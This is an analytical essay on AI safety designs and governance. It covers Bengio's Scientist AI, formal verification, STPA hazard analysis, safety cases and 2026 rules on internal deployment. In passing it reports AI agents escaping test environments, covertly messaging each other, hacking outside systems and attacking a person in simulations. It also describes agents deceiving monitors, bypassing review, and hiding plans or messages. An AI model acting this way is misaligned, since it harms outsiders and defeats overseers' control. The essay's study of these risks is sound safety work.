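A Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Before training, software would label every source as a fact or a claim. A web page arguing that the Earth is flat would become a record that a certain organisation said so on a certain date. Only direct measurements, computational results and proven statements would count as facts. The predictor would learn to explain why people made the claims in its data, and it would always have to consider the possibility that they made a claim because it is true. Users could then ask whether something is true, rather than what a person would probably say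 about it.

The training also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a bank's customers panic whenever the predictor forecasts that the bank will fail. If developers rewarded forecasts that came true after publication, they would train the predictor to cause bank failures. Under Bengio's rule, each training run uses a fixed set of data, and developers can't choose between versions of the predictor by how well their published forecasts turned out.

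The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues consider all the predictors that random initialisation could produce and group them by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. For example, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training could make dangerous ones 1,000 times as common, the probability is at most one in a million.

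Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a major harm would take many coordinated false answers, each of which underestimated the danger. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. The inequality itself is not surprising; the sizes of C and R matter more, and nobody has measured them. Internal planning might be an efficient way for a network to make good predictions, in which case training could favour networks that plan, and C could be large. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would have to either show up in the system's written explanations or produce a consistent pattern of wrong predictions. This is a plausible forecast, but nobody has yet carried out this kind of training at scale.

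The argument also has a version of the model-error problem, because harm is measured against the best estimate the data support, not against the truth. If the data contain no evidence of a danger, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it.

#### Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor without goals can easily become part of a system that has them. A short program could list the available actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carry out the most promising one and repeat. Better predictions would make this agent more capable.

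Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent such uses. They propose keeping any goals in separate code that people can inspect, and having the predictor estimate the harm from each action so that the system can withhold risky ones. This deals well with the worry that a system might develop goals nobody intended, but an owner or a thief could still remove the safeguard. A powerful predictor would therefore need the same protection against theft as any other frontier model. Developers will also face commercial pressure to build agents, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic versions as a direction of its current research.

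#### Progress so far

The system is still at an early stage. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the software that labels the data but does not provide a finished algorithm. The design also calls for training the predictor from scratch, which is more expensive than adapting an existing language model. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. In September, Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026* that Canada and Germany would give LawZero up to $300 million.

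LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine article. They will first monitor other companies' AI systems and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. This is a sensible start, because a guardrail can be useful even if customers prefer other companies' agents. It will still have to interpret those agents' plans well enough to predict the results.

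### Whether anyone can model the world and define harm

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified that bugs in its onboard software would not cause a failure. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

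Living things are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson thinks proving that a DNA sequence can't harm people would require simulating a virus and a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

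One reader of Dickson's essay objected that its argument attacks the wrong proposal, since a machine that makes DNA needs only to refuse certain known pathogens. The 2024 paper mentions machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, but it also imagines an AI that checks whether any given sequence is safe. Blocking known pathogens looks achievable, but it gives no protection against a new virus, which is what people most fear from AI-assisted biology.

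Another reply, from Agustin Martinez Suñe, is that the approach requires a quantified risk rather than a failure rate of zero. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right every time, and that prediction may be enough for the proof.

This reply does not always work, as the medicine store shows. If the model had to allow for temperature changes of 3 degrees a minute, no controller could guarantee the limits, because the equipment can correct only 2 degrees a minute. The model would then be accurate but useless. This problem is likely to be common when a model has to cover human behaviour, because a model cautious enough to include everything people might do with an AI's advice would rule out almost any advice. A commenter on the response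 to critics asked how anyone would construct a cautious but useful model of human psychology, and nobody has demonstrated one.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. But a safety model has to cover every plan that might work, which is harder than finding the one plan an attacker needs. The AI's own knowledge of the world is also stored in weights that nobody can audit.

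Harm is hard to define even with a perfect model of the world. The 2024 paper suggests that an action causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI prescribes a drug that leaves a patient mildly ill, when another drug would have cured them. The AI has done harm if the default is good medical care, but may not have if the default is no treatment. The definition gives a test for causation, but people still have to choose the default. Developers could use a simpler measure instead, but a capable AI might find ways to satisfy it while still doing harm.

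Supporters reply that every approach to safety requires people to define what they want, and that outsiders can at least criticise a written specification. They add that a specification can cover a narrow task rather than harm in general. Both points are fair, but neither helps much with an assistant that talks to millions of people on any subject.

The size of frontier models is a more manageable obstacle, because a gatekeeper can check a network's proposals without verifying the network itself. If it has a simple backup, as in the medicine store, it has to prove only that the backup could still recover after the next couple of steps. An AI might try to hide a message or a flaw in an approved answer, so *In response to critiques* suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline. Few real tasks have only one correct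 answer, though, so this works better for a calculation than for a report or a long program.

In a comment on the same post, Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates cite simple, closed systems to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. His objection is largely justified, because the existing successes are in fields like aviation and railways, where engineers already understood the systems they were modelling.

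### What cheaper proofs change

AI has made proofs much easier to get. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and that volunteers certified it within a day. Nobody had to read all those lines, because Lean checks each step with a small program called the kernel. People need to trust only the kernel and the statement of the theorem.

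This weakens one of the oldest objections to formal verification, that proofs require too much expert labour. Large proofs can still be expensive. A commenter on John D. Cook's blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) put the computing cost of one recent formal proof at $1–2 million. But a frontier developer can afford that for a component that many systems share, and smaller proofs cost far less.

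Software benefits most from formal verification, because a program is already a formal object and its designers can often say exactly what it should do. In July 2026, Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, highlighted a report that Microsoft had used Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in its production library, SymCrypt.

Proof checkers can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept an invalid proof. The proof used a shortcut that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The developers fixed the more serious problem within about three hours and the rest within five days, and a standard command would have exposed the shortcut. The bug still matters for safety because models in training also look for such shortcuts. Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder to cheat than ordinary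 tests, which is probably right if people keep the part of the checker that must be trusted small.

Making proofs easier to produce does less to help people state the right theorem. The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that a person must still judge whether it is the intended statement. If it isn't, the proof is still valid, and the kernel cannot detect the mistake. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century before anyone proved it, but there is no agreed definition of harmful advice.

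A reasonable argument in the comments on John D. Cook's blog is that easier proofs will narrow this gap, because people can revise a specification and quickly see what follows from it. AI can also look for cases in which two versions conflict. This should help with the wording of specifications, but world models also need facts that theorem proving can't supply, such as how often somebody leaves the medicine store's door open.

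Frontier developers may therefore benefit most from verifying the container around a model, because the container's job is easier to define than good behaviour. A proof about the package service through which OpenAI's agents escaped could have ruled out the flaw they exploited, if the specification had covered what they did. Such a proof would not have prevented AISI's incident, in which internet access was deliberate.

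## Whether safety should be a condition from the start of development

Verified containers, filtered data and more readable networks make a model safer only if developers choose to use them. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want to require developers to show that a system is safe before they go ahead with it. Critics reply that nobody yet knows what developers should have to show, or that the rule would apply to the wrong thing.

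### Who has to prove what

In *Make AI safe or make safe AI?* (2024), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts building a powerful system and then trying to correct its behaviour with building only systems whose design gives good reason to expect safety. He favours the second approach. He has also proposed "red lines", such as a ban on systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and wants developers to show that their systems won't cross them. If developers reply that nobody knows how to show this for a language model, he sees that as a reason to hold the model back.

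The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has made a similar proposal for US legislation. The most advanced general-purpose systems would need a licence, and developers would have to prove that a system was suitable for release. Like Russell's proposal, this would put the burden of proof on developers, but it would apply later. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* criticises rules of this type because the first formal check comes after the developer has built the system.

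Experts have mostly backed the later check, before deployment. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed specialists on 27 measures. Risk assessments and outside audits before deployment were among the three most popular, with over 60% agreement in each of four areas of risk. The survey is good evidence that experts support checks before release, but it predates the 2026 incidents in which models did harm during tests.

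### Lessons from aircraft, reactors and software

Under American and European rules, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as less than one in a billion per flight hour. No manufacturer could show this with test flights alone. By the formula for clean tests, it would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours, so engineers rely heavily on calculation. If each of two hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

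This calculation requires failure rates for the parts and good reason to think that the parts fail independently. Frontier developers have neither. A regulator that adopted aviation's numerical standard would therefore ban frontier models, and one that adopted only aviation's procedures would receive the paperwork without the calculations that should support it.

The procedures can also fail. The Boeing 737 Max passed certification in 2017, and two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the software that contributed to the crashes. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more at first, because they employ most of the people who understand the models.

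Nuclear power is a closer match for Russell's proposal than aviation. In the United States, a company needs the regulator's permission to build a reactor as well as to run it, whereas an aircraft maker can fly a prototype with a test crew long before the design is approved for passengers. Regulators can assess a reactor before it is built because engineers can predict fairly well how its design will behave, but nobody can predict a frontier model's behaviour from its training plan.

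"Secure by design" in software is a more modest precedent. In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in several other countries urged software makers to remove common weaknesses from their products instead of leaving customers to cope with them. One way to do this is to write programs in languages that prevent errors in the use of memory, which attackers often exploit. Google reported in 2024 that such errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers had written new code in safer languages, without having to rewrite all the old code.

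This worked because engineers knew exactly what caused the flaws and had a tool that prevented them. A few AI measures nearly meet those conditions, such as filtering virology papers out of the training data. But developers can only partly explain what causes a disposition like recklessness, and they have no training method that reliably prevents it. The precedent therefore supports requiring particular measures known to work, but it doesn't show that developers could meet a general requirement to build a safe model.

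### "Make Safe AI" in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has adopted "Make Safe AI" as a goal and tried to put it into practice. In 2024, its researchers proposed an "AI-45° law". If capability is on one axis of a graph and safety on the other, development should stay close to the 45° line, so that neither gets far ahead. The graph is a useful illustration of the aim, but the law can't yet be enforced because safety and capability have no common unit. Changing the scale of either axis would move a model above or below the line.

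The laboratory applied the idea in *SafeWork-R1* (2025) by training a model with reinforcement learning in several stages, using separate programs to score safety, values and knowledge. The model's safety benchmark results improved by about 47% on average, and the researchers reported no loss of general ability. This is evidence against the view that safety training always makes a model less capable.

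But the laboratory started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model's weights already contained whatever it had learned in pretraining, so SafeWork-R1 is an example of careful post-training rather than safety from the start. Its safety scores also have the usual weakness that a model can learn to do well on the kinds of questions its trainers anticipated.

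### Whether safety belongs to the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an output is harmful usually depends on how someone uses it. For example, a criminal and an honest company might both ask a model for the same polite email inviting employees to open an attachment. The danger is in the criminal's attachment, which the model never sees, so even a model with perfect judgement couldn't tell the two requests apart. They conclude that the main defences against misuse, such as email filters, have to be outside the model.

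*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* concludes that without a safety standard for a specific application, a developer that runs tests has nothing to verify the model against.

Both arguments work well against a rule that a model must be safe in general, but they are less convincing against having any model-level requirements. Some knowledge is dangerous to give to almost any stranger, and a developer can try to keep it out of the weights. Agents also make their own decisions, and missing context can't explain why Mythos 5 attacked in AISI's simulations even when it had plenty of evidence that its target was a real person.

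A requirement could instead cover a model in a stated use, with stated tools and safeguards. Such a requirement is hard to apply to a public release, since customers will find uses that nobody listed. It is easier to apply to a model used inside the company, where the developer decides what the model does and which systems it can reach.

### What an early rule could get wrong

Developers learn about risks partly by building and using models. Anthropic could not have complied with a rule requiring a full account of Mythos Preview's faults before anyone used it, because the worst ones appeared only during internal use.

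This is a good argument for small trials, but a much weaker one for using each new model widely as soon as it works. A developer can begin with a few users, no access to important systems and close monitoring. It also matters who bears the risk, since Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer in AISI's test had not agreed to take part in an experiment with agents.

An early rule could also lock in a bad method. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as an evidence dilemma, in which acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. A rule written in 2024 might well have required developers to examine models with sparse autoencoders, a method Google DeepMind gave lower priority the next year. It might also have required them to penalise models whose written reasoning contained plans to cheat, which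 can teach models to hide those plans.

Regulators can reduce this danger by specifying a result instead of a method, as aviation rules do, but they then need a way to measure the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and that developers' emerging practices often conflict with established risk management.

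Another worry is that safety requirements favour large companies. If complying costs $20 million, that adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting smaller developers. This protects competition, but it relies on cheaper models being less dangerous, which becomes less likely as better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability.

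A weak requirement might be worse than none. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. A developer that loses customers over everyday faults has a reason to fix them, but less reason to fix rare faults that mostly harm people who aren't its customers. A rule that covers only what is easy to test could push models into this valley and also give them official approval.

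### Looking for hazards with STPA

A developer can do some safety work before the model exists by analysing the system around it. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for complex systems such as aircraft. Accidents can happen in these systems even when every part works as designed. STPA treats safety as a problem of control and looks for ways people and machines could give the wrong command or fail to give the right one.

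Suppose a developer wants a new model to edit the software it uses to train later models. In the first of the analysis's four steps, the developer names the loss it wants to prevent, such as a later model with unintended aims, and the hazard that could lead to it, here a harmful change to the training software. In the second step, the developer draws the control structure, in which the new model proposes changes, a monitor reads them and raises alerts, and an engineer can reject a change or pause the model.

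In the third step, the developer takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four categories, shown here for the engineer's command to pause the agent:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The monitor accepts the agent's false explanation, so the engineer gets no alert |
| Giving it creates a hazard | The pause interrupts an update and leaves a safety check switched off |
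| It comes too late | The alert waits over a weekend while a training run begins |
| It ends too soon | The engineer restarts the agent before anyone has found the cause |

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen and change the design. To prevent the late pause, for example, the system could stop the agent automatically after a serious alert and require two people to restart it. The first row shows that the engineer shouldn't depend entirely on a monitor that reads the agent's own account of its work.

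None of this requires a finished model, so a regulator could reasonably ask for it before training. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius tried the method on a published outline of an argument for controlling an AI agent. He found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't show how many hazards the method would catch in a real company.

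STPA also has no built-in way to estimate how likely a hazard is. It depends on people imagining what could go wrong, and an agent may find a route that nobody imagined. For example, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service for software packages, a connection that an analyst could easily have left off a diagram.

### From hazards to a safety case

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the developer has dealt with those hazards well enough for a particular use. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reported that some developers had begun to explore safety cases. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with its eight numbered claims, resembles one.

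For the agent in the example, the main claim might be that it can edit the training software for three months without a harmful change affecting a later model. Three smaller claims could support this: the agent can't get around the review, the review catches harmful changes, and if the review misses one, the company will discover the damage while it can still return to an earlier snapshot. To check the second claim, testers might plant 60 harmful changes. If the review caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3/60, or 5%.

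Suppose that the agent also has a 2% chance of getting around the review on any attempt, and that the company would fail to discover a missed change in time in 10% of cases. If we count every bypass as a disaster, an attempt succeeds when the agent bypasses the review or when both later defences fail:

P(harm) ≤ 0.02 + P(review misses it and nobody discovers it in time)

If the two later failures are independent, the second term is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and the total is 2.5%. But a change subtle enough to get past the reviewers may also be hard to discover afterwards. In the worst case, the company never discovers the changes that the review misses, so the second term is 5% and the total is 7%. These figures are per attempt, so even 2.5% would be poor protection against an agent that tried every day.

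The main benefit of writing the argument down is that a critic can see which claim matters most. Here the critic should ask whether the two later defences are independent, and could test this by planting subtler changes. A long list of test results would make that weakness much harder to see.

Safety cases have a mixed history. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire in flight and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe, treated the task as paperwork and missed the danger. An AI developer that writes its own case under pressure to release a model could easily do the same, so the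 case needs an outside critic with time and authority.

AISI wrote in December 2026 that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. Even a carefully reviewed safety case for a current agent therefore has to rely heavily on the agent's limited abilities or on the barriers around it. Russell's stricter standard would require the developer to show that the system itself won't cross a red line, which would stop most frontier development today. He would accept that result, but governments that want the benefits of frontier models probably would not.

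### Before training, internal use or release

Safety checks usually happen just before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that this suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer. A frontier model can cause harm before it has any customers, since thieves can steal it and agents can attack outsiders during tests. Checking only at release also misses models that a company never releases.

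Important models of that kind now exist. *AI employees sound alarm*, a November Axios report by Mills (2026), drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some favoured keeping future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous and shared their worries with a reporter, so they may not be typical, but both companies have confirmed that unreleased models were involved in serious incidents.

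Keeping the least trusted models internal reduces misuse by the public, but it also gives those models to the people who use AI to build later models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A rule that applied only to releases would make this problem worse, because a company could avoid the rule by using its best model privately.

Safeguards on models used inside companies can also be weaker than those on public products. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), an October report in Fortune, quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that internal models had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that companies had not deployed some internal safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name one. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off their usual safeguards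 for the hacking tests that went wrong, but that is weak evidence about how they protect models in everyday internal work. Chan's stronger point is that the evaluations companies publish may not represent the conditions in which they use the models.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal deployment and test models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, before using them internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that companies typically use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release. For Mythos Preview, the period was at least six weeks.

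At this point the developer has a model to test and can still limit what it can access. But it is hard to decide when internal use begins, because testing a model already means using it. The condition could instead depend on access. A model might run in a sealed environment without special permission, but need a safety case before it can write to company systems, work unattended or help train another model. Some faults appear only in use, so the developer would also have to update the safety case as it learned more. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators assess internal use continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

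If safety were a condition for starting training, a regulator would have no model to test but could check whether the weights will be secure, who can stop the run, what the data filter removes and whether the test environments are closed. Some of these measures take years to build. The condition would also need to cover later stages of training. Pretraining on a fixed set of documents gives the model little chance to act on anything, but reinforcement learning lets agents use tools and look for ways around obstacles, which makes it more like testing a system in operation than building one.

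Release still needs its own check, because it exposes the model to far more people, some of them malicious. The check should be strictest when a developer publishes the weights, since it can't take them back.

The evidence best supports asking developers for preparations before training, a safety case before a model gets powerful internal access, and another safety case before release. The check before internal access would fill the largest gap, and it comes when the developer has a model to test and still has time to act on the results.

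### What developers must do now

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict a model's sale.

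An accompanying code of practice describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused. The code goes further than most rules because signatories agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The companies judge this themselves, using criteria they have largely set.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes what Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call a "trust but verify" approach. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They must also explain how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law therefore covers internal deployment, but mostly by requiring companies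 to provide information. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, and the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they have since agreed to. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, and the companies aim to hold a board-level review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves", which is fair as long as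 the companies write their own standards and choose their own auditors.

| | Before training | Before internal use | Before release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission if the model will pass the computing threshold | Disputed | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Binding |
| EU code of practice | Continue only if the company finds the risks acceptable | Same condition | Same condition, and a report to the Commission | Voluntary |
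| SB 53 | No separate condition | Follow the published process for reviewing risks | Publish a report on the model | Binding |
| White House Accord | No separate condition | No separate condition | No separate condition | Voluntary |

None of these rules requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training, using or releasing a model.

Two company documents point towards stricter rules. Amodei wants legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The last two would restrict what happens inside a company, which current law barely does. Anthropic's training delay and its 14-day wait are voluntary first steps that it can drop at any time.

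Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as THE Journal reported in September 2026, requires the company's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement is relevant to the year's incidents, since many of the agents misbehaved after receiving tasks with no permitted solution. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. That version will still only state how Microsoft wants its models to behave, so someone will have to test whether they comply.

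Britain has no law on frontier AI safety. AISI wrote in October 2026 that it was not seeking to impose requirements and would work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. This approach reduces the risk of writing a weak method into law, but developers can ignore the advice without breaking any rule. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of controls on training and internal deployment, of evidence of safety before release, and of a power to halt deployment. It also notes that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation for access to new models.

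The EU may soon learn how far its AI Act applies to models in development. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other systems. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers the incidents. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the companies had meant to test their agents on practice targets. The argument for exemption is stronger for a research model that never went on sale than for a new test of an existing product. If the lawyers are right, the EU's binding duties would not cover some of the most dangerous work that developers do.
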